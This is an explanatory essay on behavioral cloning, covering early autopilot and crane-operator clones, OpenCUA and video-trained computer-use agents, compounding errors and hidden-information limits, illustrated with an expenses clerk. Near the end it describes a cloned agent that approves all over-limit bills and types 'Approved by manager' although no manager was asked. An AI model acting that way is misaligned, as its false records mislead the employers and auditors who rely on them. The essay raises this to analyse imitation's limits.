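The clones also could not handle much variation in the starting conditions, or disturbances during the flight. Sammut traced this partly to the pilots' competence. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the log contains few examples of getting back on course. In a later student project, Arentz added random disturbances to the simulator while people were flying, so the pilots had to keep recovering. The rules learned from their flights worked much better under changed conditions.

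More varied recordings could not fix everything, because the clones had no representation of a goal. A pilot who is too low knows she needs to climb, and she can add thrust or raise the nose, trying one if the other fails. A clone only links certain instrument readings to a certain movement of the controls, so in a situation unlike any in the log, it cannot work out which action would help. Bratko observed that the operator's goal affects each action but is not part of the recorded state of the system, because it "only exists in the operator's brain".

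### Cranes and poles

Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko trained programs to copy the recorded actions of people operating a simulated dockside crane. The container hangs by a rope from the crane's trolley and swings as the trolley moves. Beginners wait for the swinging to die down, but an experienced operator slows the trolley so that the container overtakes it, then speeds up to catch the container just above the target.

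Six volunteers learned the task from a picture of the crane. Another six saw only six instrument readings, and nobody told them they were controlling a crane. The second group did just as well. Sammut took this as a sign that the skill doesn't depend on reasoning about how a crane works, though an experiment with six people in each group could have missed a modest difference.

The researchers asked operators to describe their skill, but nobody managed to turn the descriptions into a working program. Similar advice could still help another person. Urbančič describes six volunteers who practiced alone for 200 trials each, compared notes, and then did 50 more. One cut his best time from about 76 seconds to 57, and he credited a single numerical detail he hadn't known. Another, who had not yet found a consistent approach, was just confused by the advice. So at least part of the skill could be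 put into words, but the words helped only someone who already had most of the rest.

Cloning the crane operators worked, but not reliably. Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, wrote that typically well below half of the clones from such methods could do their task. Slow, cautious operators were by far the easiest to copy. The fastest operators let the load swing widely and then stopped it with exact timing, which the decision trees reproduced badly. This counts against the idea that recordings of highly skilled people make especially good training data.

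A successful clone could work quite differently from the person it copied. Bratko had eight students learn pole balancing from four moving bars on a screen, without telling them what the bars stood for. Two who had learned to do it spent about a week trying to write their skill down as a program and failed, although there is a one-line solution in control theory. "Some of our control decisions are reflex", they reported. One of them, Andrej Zalar, later gave a learning program two carefully made recordings of himself, and it produced several working controllers. But the one Bratko examined changed the direction of its push about five times as often as Zalar did, and its motion looked more like the textbook solution than like his.

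Bratko came closer to Zalar's style by replacing exact numbers with features that a person can see, such as which way the pole is leaning and whether it is falling. In effect, the new tree pushed in one direction until the pole had swung back roughly to upright, then pushed the other way. Its motion resembled Zalar's, and a novice could probably learn it. However, the task was to bring the cart to the middle of the track, and pruning had removed the cart's position from the tree because its influence on the recorded actions was too irregular. Bratko therefore had to work out by experiment when the controller should steer left or right.

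### Putting the goals back

Several researchers tried to repair the clones by giving them goals. In Stirling's system, CHURPS, the expert rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affected each of her goals. She also had to define those goals far more exactly. For the original clones, the left turn was complete when the compass heading was between 140° and 180°. For CHURPS, the bank also had to be within 2° of 25°, and pitch, airspeed and rate of climb had to be within target ranges. The resulting controllers were smoother and could cope when a control failed, but building them meant going back to the expert with questions.

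Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, tried to learn pilots' goals from the recordings. Their system, GRAIL, learned one set of rules for what a pilot aims at, such as a certain nose angle at a certain height, and another for how to use the controls to achieve it. For takeoff, it needed one recorded flight instead of the 30 the older method had used, and its rules took up 65 lines of code instead of 221. The older method's rules for the approach to landing took up 8,542 lines, probably too many for anyone to understand the pilot's skill by reading them. GRAIL's took up 680, but it had not yet landed the plane.

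Later work on the crane made the same split and got further. An ordinary clone computes its action directly from the current state. Suc and Bratko instead learned a target for the next moment, together with a model of how the crane responds, so that the controller could

choose the action A that minimizes the difference between model(state, A) and the target

From one recording by the fastest operator, they derived a target speed for the trolley:

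v = 0.902 + 0.090x − 0.0018x² + 0.050φ

Here x is the trolley's position, from 0 at the start to 60 at the destination, and φ is the angle of the rope. The terms in x make the trolley speed up until a little before halfway and then slow down. The last term reproduces the operator's trick for damping the swing, which is to speed the trolley up as the angle grows and slow it as the angle shrinks.

They then kept only the general shape of this rule and tried many versions of it. In one set of tests, they changed the starting position and rope angle, which usually makes ordinary clones fail, and 162 of 180 runs succeeded. In another set, the best version finished in 38 seconds, compared with 51 for the fastest human. It was faster partly because the researchers had used their own knowledge of the task to select versions that traveled fast.

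The same approach worked for flying. In *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut took ten clones that had completed a circuit in calm air and tested them in turbulence. All ten finished the circuit fully or with small misses. Eight also managed a changed route with a climbing right turn, which no pilot had demonstrated. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) had also reused learned maneuvers on a new route.

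The clones learned how to steer towards a goal, but people still set much of that goal. Šuc and colleagues marked the route with square windows in the sky and gave the clones the direction of the next window. They also chose the quantities, such as roll and pitch, for which the clones learned targets.

When the autopilot in a system called Parvaz went wrong, the trainer could either explain the correction by adding a ripple-down rule, the kind of exception that Compton's experts wrote, or demonstrate it by taking over the controls. Bain and Sammut report that people could write rules for most of the flight, but some found it easier to demonstrate the difficult parts, especially the landing.

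### From the cockpit to the office

Sammut proposed limiting behavioral cloning to skills that people use without thinking. A fighter responds too quickly for its pilot to think consciously, while a 747 responds so slowly that its pilot has to plan ahead. A hand-written "chairman" program would store the goals and select which cloned skill to use. This seemed workable because skilled operators usually know what they are trying to achieve, even when they can't explain how they do it.

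A clerk's work is harder to divide this way. Tabbing through a claim form is a fast skill, and noticing that a bill looks odd may be one too. Deciding whether to call about the bill takes some thought, but that thought starts from what she noticed. Her overall goal, paying legitimate expenses, is easy to state, but a chairman needs exact conditions, such as the distance of 42,000 feet that triggered the left turn in the simulator. For the clerk, somebody would have to specify when a bill is strange enough to ask about, and knowledge engineers had struggled to get that sort of knowledge from interviews.

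One early clone handled a task with slower decisions. Kerr and Kibira, whose work Sammut reviews, recorded a person's decisions over 200 shifts in assigning workers to the stations of a telephone factory. They tested the resulting clone on 25 simulated shifts with random variations. The clone got significantly more telephones through the line than an automatic scheduler built by conventional optimization, and did at least as well as the person.

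This is the most encouraging early result for office work, because allocating staff is a management decision that a person has time to think about. But the researchers decided in advance which events should prompt a new allocation, and they reduced each decision to a few numbers, such as the backlog at each station and the number of telephones still to make.

The flight experiments had a similar advantage. Bain and Sammut noted that the simulator's data contained everything needed to describe the state of the aircraft, so a clone couldn't fail because the pilot knew something about the plane that the data left out. The researchers could also test trees until they found one that worked, because crashes in the simulator did no harm. A claims office has neither a complete record of what its clerks know nor a safe way to test bad rules, so a faulty clone might go unnoticed until it had refused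 a legitimate hotel bill.

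## How do recordings of computer use become an agent today?

The cloned autopilots learned only from pilots' logs, but a computer-use agent today starts from a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on vast amounts of text and images. Before it is trained on any recordings, it can read an invoice, recognize a spreadsheet and explain what a "Save" button does, so it needs the recordings mainly to learn how to act.

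The companies with the strongest agents publish little about how they turn recordings into agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) described an open alternative in *OPENCUA* and released their recording tool, data, code and models. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Hong Kong or at Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company.

### From raw recording to training examples

The OpenCUA team recruited annotators through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies. It gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites and encouraged them to demonstrate complicated tasks, such as those involving several programs. A tool running in the background on each annotator's own computer captured video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree, the structured description of buttons and text that screen readers use. The annotator then reviewed the recording,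 edited it if necessary, and submitted it with a written instruction describing the goal. People checked every submission.

The resulting public dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps each. About 12,000 come from Windows, and about 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

One of the team's example tasks is to insert a table with 5 rows and 2 columns in the "Features" slide of a presentation. If an annotator records herself doing this, the raw log may contain thousands of events, because the mouse sends a signal for every small movement. A set of rules merges these events into a few meaningful actions. The mouse's path to the "Insert" menu and the click at the end become a single click at certain coordinates. Separate key presses become a typed string, Ctrl and C become one shortcut, and many small turns of the scroll wheel become one scroll. The software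 then adds a final action, "terminate", so that the model also learns when to stop.

Each action then needs a matching image of the screen. Sammut's group had faced the same problem with their pilots and settled for a fixed delay. For a click, the OpenCUA software goes back to the moment before the mouse began to move, then searches further back for the last frame that looks clearly different. It doesn't use the frame just before the click because the pointer is already on the right button by then, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be.

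This removes the giveaway, but the result is still a guess about what the person was responding to. The guess is nearly always good enough for the table on the slide, but it is less reliable when the claims clerk refuses a bill because of a note she read ten screens earlier. By default, the model gets only three screenshots and a short text history of the earlier actions. The researchers found that using five screenshots worked only slightly better and made training slower.

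Wang and colleagues also had to deal with mistakes in the demonstrations, since behavior cloning normally rewards a model for predicting those too. Earlier projects had asked annotators for perfect demonstrations. Wang and colleagues kept the mistakes and had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare the screens before and after each step. If it judged a step wrong or redundant, training skipped that step, but the agent could still learn from the correction that followed. This should work well for a misplaced click, because the wrong menu opens, but less well when the clerk approves a bill she should have refused, because the screens before and after look the same as they would for a correct approval.

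### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples. OpenCUA used behavior cloning for this step, with the written instruction as an additional input.

When the researchers fine-tuned a model directly on 27,000 recordings, it completed only 4.4 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, the standard test for such agents. With their full recipe, the same number of recordings produced a model that completed 18.5 percent. They attributed much of the improvement to added reasoning, text that a model writes afterwards to explain each recorded action.

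OpenCUA-72B, the largest OpenCUA model, started as Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and was trained further in two stages. The first stage used about 250 billion tokens (pieces of words or images). Much of it trained grounding, which means matching a description such as "the Insert menu" to a spot on the screen, but it also included tutorials and general text. The second stage used 16 billion tokens and concentrated on carrying out whole tasks. The training data included 8,000 recordings of another AI agent at work, so the model's results don't come from human demonstrations alone.

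Adding more recordings helped, even though most came from other operating systems. On OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, a smaller model's score rose from 9.8 to 18.5 percent when the researchers added 17,000 Windows and macOS recordings and 3,000 Ubuntu recordings to its original 7,000 Ubuntu recordings. The model must therefore have learned some things more general than the button layout of one system.

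### What OSWorld tests

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks in a real operating system inside a virtual machine. The agent starts each task with certain files or programs already open and gets an instruction, such as to reopen the last closed browser tab. When the agent finishes, a script checks the result. At the test's release, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks and the best model about 12 percent. In July 2025 the team repaired faulty tasks and checks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified.

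Wang and colleagues also held back 100 of their own recorded tasks to measure how often a model picks an acceptable action at each step. They listed several correct actions for a step where there was more than one. Comparing the two tests shows how different it is to match a demonstrator and to finish a job:

| Model | Steps matched | OSWorld-Verified tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before any OpenCUA training | 67.0% | 5.0% |
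| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 34.8% |

A model that chose an acceptable action two times out of three finished one task in twenty. OpenAI's agent matched fewer of the recorded steps than OpenCUA-7B but finished more tasks, partly because the OpenCUA models had trained on recordings much like those in the matching test. The same overlap would occur if a company trained and tested an agent on its own clerks' logs. OpenCUA-72B, which is missing from the matching results, completed 45.0 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the best result for an open model at the time.

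OSWorld measures good choices in new cases, but only in a narrow sense. The scoring script usually accepts either a menu or a keyboard shortcut, so the agent can work differently from a person. However, the instruction normally specifies the result. In an expenses task of this kind, the instruction would be to approve a certain claim, and the script would check only that the claim was approved, not whether it deserved approval.

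### Learning from video without an input log

People have also posted huge numbers of tutorials and other screen recordings online, but these have no log of clicks and keystrokes. An inverse dynamics model can fill in the log by inferring each action from the screens before and after it.

An inverse dynamics model infers each action from a recording that also shows the result, which is much easier than deciding what to do. If a "K" appears in a text box, the person almost certainly pressed K. If a claim's status changes to "Approved", somebody probably clicked "Approve". An agent has to choose the action before seeing the result, so accurate labels are not evidence that a model could have made the decision itself.

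In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on OpenCUA's raw recordings, using the input logs as the correct answers. One part of the model finds when each action happens and what type it is, such as a click or a scroll. The other identifies details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. The researchers collected YouTube tutorials, kept the stretches where a mouse pointer was visible most of the time, and used the model to label 39,000 videos. This produced 1.52 million steps, more than three times as many as AgentNet contains.

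The researchers then trained a small vision-language model, first on the labeled videos and then on human demonstrations. It completed 15.8 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, while a model trained only on the demonstrations completed 9.3 percent. Part of the gain seems to come from letting the agent use more computation during the test. On OpenCUA's matching test, adding the videos raised the score from 64.1 to 69.3 percent.

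Tutorial presenters usually explain what they are doing. Lu and colleagues gave a language model the narration from a minute before each action to a minute after it, and the model used this to write down the action's purpose. Office recordings lack this narration because a clerk working through claims doesn't explain her actions aloud.

Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, has used the same method on a far larger scale. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports that the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings that contractors had labeled, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. The company trained its agent, FDM-1, on part of that video. FDM-1 works from continuous video and predicts key presses and small mouse movements without writing out any reasoning first. It can take in nearly two hours of video at once, so a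 note the clerk read ten screens ago would still be available to it.

On the company's own tests, training on machine-labeled video produced better mouse control than training on the contractors' recordings, but slower progress in typing and remembering words. The company attributes the slower progress to errors in the labels. FDM-1 can model gears in design software and, with under an hour of extra training data, steer a car around a block using arrow keys. Both show impressive control, but the company published no result for a task like judging an expense claim. It has since announced in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that it raised $75 million to train with far more computing power, but it does not seem to have released a successor.

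### Demonstrations made to order and logs of real work

Meta's tool recorded people doing their regular jobs, while the OpenCUA annotators' job was to make recordings. Each of their recordings covers one task, with a beginning, an end and an instruction.

A log of the clerk's day, by contrast, would mix actions from different claims. She opens the $260 hotel bill, answers a message about another claim, looks up the dates of a trade fair, goes to lunch, and comes back to the bill. The log has no labels showing which actions belong to which claim or what she was trying to do. Training like OpenCUA's needs an instruction, so a person or a program has to supply one.

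The closest published solution again uses tutorials. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) considered every run of consecutive actions in each video. A vision-language model wrote an objective that each run would achieve, and the researchers discarded runs that were incomplete or made no sense. An agent could then look up a suitable run while working on a new task. This improved a strong agent's score on OSWorld-Verified by 2.1 percentage points.

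This would be hard to apply to the clerk's log. A video with 40 actions has 780 possible runs, while a working day with 5,000 actions has about 12.5 million. Other ways of looking for boundaries need less computation, but the interruptions would still be a problem because no run of consecutive actions contains all her work on the hotel bill and nothing else.

An objective written afterwards can also reveal the decision. A model might describe the clerk's actions as "Approve the $260 hotel bill". An agent trained on this instruction learns how to approve a bill, which is the easy part. To learn *whether* to approve it, the agent would need the clerk's actual instruction, which was more like "deal with these claims". OpenCUA had a similar problem with screenshots that showed the pointer already resting on the right button, but the researchers could fix that by picking an earlier frame.

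Even so, workplace logs record choices that have consequences, which the clerk makes with her usual care. In a demonstration made to order, an annotator who invents an expense claim has no budget to protect and no manager to answer to, so her choice to approve it means very little.

### Errors in long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real office tasks can be much longer. OSWorld 2.0, a newer and separate test from the original OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to the research group Epoch AI. The tasks require an average of about 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 in the original, according to a tally by the company Steel. If each call is one step, the same agent would complete a 318-call task about 4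 percent of the time.

This arithmetic treats every step as equally hard, but an agent that has made a mistake may reach a screen that no demonstration contains, where it is more likely to make another. The cloned autopilots had failed in this way after a disturbance. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose a copy of an expert errs with probability ε on the situations the expert meets, and a task has T steps. Each wrong step costs at most 1. Then

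cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the copy has T chances to go off course, and each time it may get up to T steps wrong. With ε at 1 percent and T at 50, an agent whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make half a mistake per task on average. An agent that got everything wrong after its first mistake would average about 11. The bound is 25 mistakes, and it quadruples when the task doubles in length.

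Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some tasks the learner's extra error, compared with the expert's, does grow with the square of the task's length. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner do the work while the expert says what she would have done in each situation. The learner then trains on situations its own mistakes lead to, as well as those the expert reaches. If the expert could recover from those mistakes, the extra error grows only in proportion to the task's length. But DAgger needs the expert's time, which old recordings can't replace.

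For years researchers took this as a basic weakness of behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is less general than it seemed. They analyzed the usual form of cloning, which maximizes log-probabilities. With n recordings, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward of the expert − reward of the copy ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a task can give and |Π| is the number of different ways of behaving that the model could learn. The length of the task does not appear. If every step earns a reward, R grows with the length, but the loss still grows only in proportion to it.

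This is consistent with the 61 percent figure, which assumed that the error rate stays at 1 percent however long the task is. Foster and colleagues show that it need not. When the same rule governs every step, a longer recording has more examples of the rule, so the model can learn it more accurately. Their proof puts an upper limit on the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a task, and that limit falls as the number of recordings grows. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse on longer tasks.

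The result depends on strong assumptions. The model must be able to represent the expert's behavior exactly and must use the same settings at every step, as neural networks generally do. The expert must also always act the same way in the same situation. If she doesn't, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. On screen, the clerk who approves three out of ten identical-looking bills appears to act differently in the same situation, even if she follows her manager's answers perfectly. The better guarantee is therefore least likely to apply to decisions that depend on hidden information.

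How much errors accumulate in practice depends on whether the agent can undo them. Bang, Park and colleagues (October 2026) tested this ability in *Lost in Recovery*. They took tasks that an agent had completed and pushed the agent off course partway through. Then they let it continue and checked whether it got back to where it had been. To check for hidden errors, they replayed the rest of the original actions and confirmed that the task still came out right.

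The agents rarely tried to go back. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open agent in the study, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the agents the earlier screen and told them to restore it, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much smaller for models with heavy extra training on computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on examples that always move forward may weaken an ability the models already have.

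That is plausible, and it would be a reason not to train agents only to copy clean demonstrations. But the specialized models also differ from the general ones in other ways, and EvoCUA's training included reinforcement learning, so copying can't be the only cause. The first test was also strict, since an agent that repaired the damage and finished the task another way would have counted as failing to recover.

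Explicit recovery changed scores on whole tasks only slightly. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3 to 71.8 percent on OSWorld, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9 to 51.6 percent, apparently because its failed attempts to go back made things worse. The researchers ran each test only twice, and the differences are within or close to the variation between runs.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning in the leading agents

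According to Standard Intelligence, developers usually build a computer-use agent by fine-tuning a vision-language model on contractor-annotated screenshots, then using reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company is promoting an alternative, so it has some interest in making the usual method look limited. But its description fits what others have published, and the leading companies have not given a more exact account of how much each stage contributes.

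Their agents now score well above any agent known to rely mainly on copying. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent models from four companies with reported scores of 78.7 to 86.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified, above the human score of 72.4 percent. A copy of the official results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent in August, and a system from the company Intelligence Indeed at 90.2 percent. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran newer models on a representative set of 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6 percent.

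OpenCUA-72B's 45.0 percent shows roughly what fine-tuning on recordings could achieve in 2025. Newer agents do better partly because they start from much better pretrained models, and not only because of reinforcement learning. Pretraining is largely imitation, since a language model learns to predict what people wrote next. Imitation in general has therefore probably contributed a great deal to the leading agents, though recordings of people's clicks may have contributed rather little.

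These scores also suggest that other companies' models already have the basic skills Meta said it wanted. If recordings of employees can still add something, it is more likely to be knowledge of how a particular office works, or the judgment Zuckerberg seemed to have in mind.

Long tasks remain much harder. On OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9 percent in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests. But the best agent in Steel's tally, Muse Spark 1.3, fully completed only 32.0 percent of the tasks. The second figure may matter more to an employer, because when work is only partly correct, someone has to find the errors before anyone can use the rest.

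## What can no amount of screen recording reveal?

People who know a particular office often base their judgment on things that never appear on screen, such as what a manager said on the phone. Recording more activity shrinks many gaps in training data, but not this one, because of how behavior cloning works.

### Averaging over hidden information

Write *o* for everything the recording shows up to the moment of a decision, and *u* for the hidden information. The expert uses both when she chooses an action *a*, but a model that copies her has only *o*. With enough recordings and a flexible enough model, the probability that the copy gives to each action approaches

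P(a | o) = Σᵤ P(u | o) · P(a | o, u)

The last factor is how often the expert takes action *a* when the screen shows *o* and she knows *u*. The copy's probability of taking *a* is the average of that frequency over all values of *u*, weighted by how common each value is when the screen shows *o*. Behavior cloning produces this average because its score is highest when the predicted probabilities equal the recorded frequencies, as in the example of the clerk who approved three out of ten identical-looking bills.

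Suppose the clerk's office now has a more lenient manager, who agrees by phone to 70 percent of the over-limit bills that look identical on the screen. The clerk approves those and refuses the rest. A model trained to imitate her from screen recordings will give approval a probability of 0.7 for every such bill.

If the clone samples its choice, it approves a random 70 percent of the over-limit bills. It and the clerk both approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of them and both refuse 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, so they agree 58 percent of the time. If the clone always takes the likelier action, agreement rises to 70 percent, even though the clone then approves every over-limit bill, including those it should refuse, and so no longer checks them at all.

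A thousand times as many recordings would make the 70 percent estimate more precise but would change neither figure. A larger model would do no better, because nothing on the screens distinguishes one bill from the next.

A clone can agree with the clerk more often if the manager's answer appears on screen. If half the cases carry a visible note of it, the clone can follow the note in those and take the likelier action in the rest, which raises agreement to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85 percent. This assumes that the manager is as likely to write a note for a refusal as for an approval. If he notes every refusal and only some approvals, a missing note means he approved, and the clone can agree with the clerk every time.

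Removing content from a recording, as Zuckerberg said Meta did, hides that content from the model.

When the action is an amount rather than a yes or no, the average may be something the expert would never choose. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline pricing, where experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. Suppose an airline charges $100 on ordinary days and $300 during festivals, both kinds of day are equally common, and the data don't distinguish them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is $200 every day.

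Shao and colleagues distinguish information that only the expert has from noise that the expert doesn't know about either. In their example, operating costs raise or lower the final price after the expert has set the profit margin. The same noise affects past prices, so a clone that uses them can fail to match even the expert's average choice. Their method corrects for this by relying on older parts of the history, which the current noise has not affected. But it can't reveal the festival unless the history contains some evidence of it.

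Hidden information is much less of a problem when it is the same in every case than when it changes from bill to bill, as the manager's answer does. Suppose that before the recording began, the clerk read a memo allowing $300 a night in Geneva. The memo never appears on the screen, but all her decisions about Geneva reflect it, so a model can learn the rule from them. *u* has only one value here, so there is nothing to average.

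Research on language models has found a similar difference. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a study of a training method in which a model learns from a version of itself that has extra information. The method worked when the extra information was a rule shared by many inputs, such as a standing instruction, and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to one problem. Training a language model is very different from working in an accounts department, but the result is what the formula predicts. Much of what an experienced clerk knows but never says is probably more like the memo than the phone call, which may be the best reason for optimism about recordings.

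### When hidden information does no harm

A clone can sometimes do as well as the expert without seeing everything she sees. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when this is possible. Their example is learning to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but not the tail lights of the car ahead, which the driver also uses.

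In the simplified version, every quantity has two possible values, and a driver who responds correctly to the tail light always scores 1. A clone that makes each choice exactly as often as she does in each traffic situation matches the recorded behavior perfectly but scores 0.5 on average, no better than a coin toss.

In the simplest safe case, the imitator sees everything that directly influenced the expert's choice, and no hidden factor connects that choice with the rest of the situation. Ordinary behavior cloning then gets the same results as the expert.

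Zhang and colleagues also give a more general condition. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, except that the arrows leading out of the expert's action are erased. Her action and the result may still be connected, because something else influences both. If some set of recorded facts blocks every such connection, a clone that uses those facts will match the expert's results. Blocking the connections means that once you know those facts, you can learn nothing more from her choice about the circumstances that decide whether it will turn out well.

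The driver's choice fails this test because her braking reveals that the tail light is on, and the tail light affects whether braking is right. The clerk's approval fails in the same way, since it reveals that the manager said yes.

Other hidden influences change what the clerk does without affecting the result. She might put a travel claim in the morning or the afternoon payment run depending on when her meetings are. A model trained to imitate her that can't see her calendar will choose a run at random and often disagree with her. But if the bank sends both runs at the end of the day, travelers receive their money at the same time either way, so the model does the job just as well as she does.

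These guarantees apply to a given causal diagram. When the general condition fails, there is at least one situation consistent with the diagram in which no clone can match the expert, though Zhang and colleagues show that the particular data may still make imitation possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the condition to tasks with several decisions. Both results require somebody to supply the diagram, which a log of clicks doesn't contain. A company would need to ask people who understand the work what depends on what, which brings back some of the interviewing that recording was supposed to replace.

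### Reasons that always coincide

A recording can also mislead a model when the expert's real reason is visible, because two rules may fit the recording equally well, as the two readings of the $200 limit did. Suppose every over-limit bill the clerk approved came from the sales team and was for a trade fair. A million more records with the same pattern would not show which of the two mattered, but the clerk's decision on one engineer's over-limit trade fair bill would. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots, describes a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. A robot could learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and this would work in every demonstration.

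*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a case where the misleading cue is an effect of the expert's own action. Two models learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One gets a view of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets only the road. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so during any stretch of braking the light predicts more braking. The first model learns to brake when the light is on. It then drives worse than the second, despite having more information, because the light that triggers its braking stays off until it brakes.

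They tested this on three Atari games and two simple control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the model with the extra information predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that saw the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

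An office has many cues like the brake light. When the clerk decides to refuse a bill, she may open a comment box to explain why before she clicks "Refuse". In the recordings, an open comment box predicts refusal almost perfectly. A clone that relies on it will never refuse anything unless it has separately learned when to open the box. OpenCUA removed one such cue by using screenshots from before the mouse pointer reached the button, but this was possible only because the researchers knew what to look for.

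The misleading cue is often the expert's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. People tend to continue what they are doing, so a model trained to imitate them can score well by repeating their previous action. Similarly, *UI-Mate* (2026) warns that a computer-use agent following a demonstration may copy its next step without checking the screen, which fails when the live program looks different from the demonstration.

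An agent can learn a coincidental pattern even when the pattern has exceptions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents on factual questions that called for a web search and mathematics questions that called for running code. They added an irrelevant formatting instruction to the factual questions. When they later added the same instruction to difficult mathematics questions, the rate of pointless web searches rose by 22 percentage points. The effect was still 12 points when 80 percent of the training examples containing the instruction were factual questions, and it vanished at 70 percent.

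Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than cloning and ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold may not carry over. The shortcut also appeared only for a tool the agent had learned to use well. Still, their results suggest that an office log may need a fair number of cases where a coincidence doesn't hold before a model reliably learns the right reason.

To address this problem, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then worked out which inputs to keep, either by letting different versions attempt the task or by asking the expert about situations where the versions disagreed. On the simple control tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough. On the Atari games, attempts helped but questions to the expert did not. Trial runs are harder to arrange in a claims office, because each one affects whether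 somebody's hotel bill gets paid.

A person who understands the task can also tell the model which inputs to ignore. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports simulations in which a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. The expert knew which way the robot was facing. The imitator did not, but it had a compass that the wind disturbed. Ordinary imitation methods used the compass and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. The best methods used a causal diagram to exclude the compass, and achieved 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average across the tasks. They never learned the robot's orientation, but its position and movements were enough. The researchers could supply a correct diagram because they had built the simulated world, but no office can count on having one.

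### Agents that treat their own guesses as evidence

Hidden information causes further trouble once a clone starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is, so she always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew.

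The model is an excellent predictor of the expert. It can't predict which box she will choose, but once she opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks box 1 at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert in the recordings always found one. But a random pick has only a one-half chance of finding the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

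The error lies in how the model updates its estimate of the hidden fact *u* after an action *a*. When the expert acts, her choice is evidence, so

P(u | a) ∝ P(u) · P(a | u)

When the model acts without knowing *u*, its choice is not evidence, and the estimate should stay where it was:

P(u | do(a)) = P(u)

The notation do(*a*) means that the action *a* came from outside the process that produced the recordings. A model trained only to continue recordings treats its own actions as if they came from that process, as the expert's did.

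Suppose the clerk receives ten over-limit bills a day, and each needs a manager's approval. A lenient manager is on duty 70 percent of days and approves them all, while a strict one covers the remaining days and refuses them all. The clerk knows which manager is on duty, but the screen doesn't show it.

A model that predicts the clerk's decisions from recordings will get the first bill right 70 percent of the time. Her first decision reveals which manager is on duty, so the model gets the other nine right and scores 97 percent overall. If the model replaces her, it approves the first bill because approval is more likely. The day's history then contains the model's own approval. In the recordings, an approval always meant the lenient manager was on duty, so the model approves the other nine too. On the strict manager's days it gets all ten wrong, which brings its overall accuracy down to 70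 percent. No test on held-out recordings would have revealed this drop.

The same error can produce false records. If the clerk always types "Approved by manager" after approving an over-limit bill, an agent that copies her will type it too, even though nobody called the manager.

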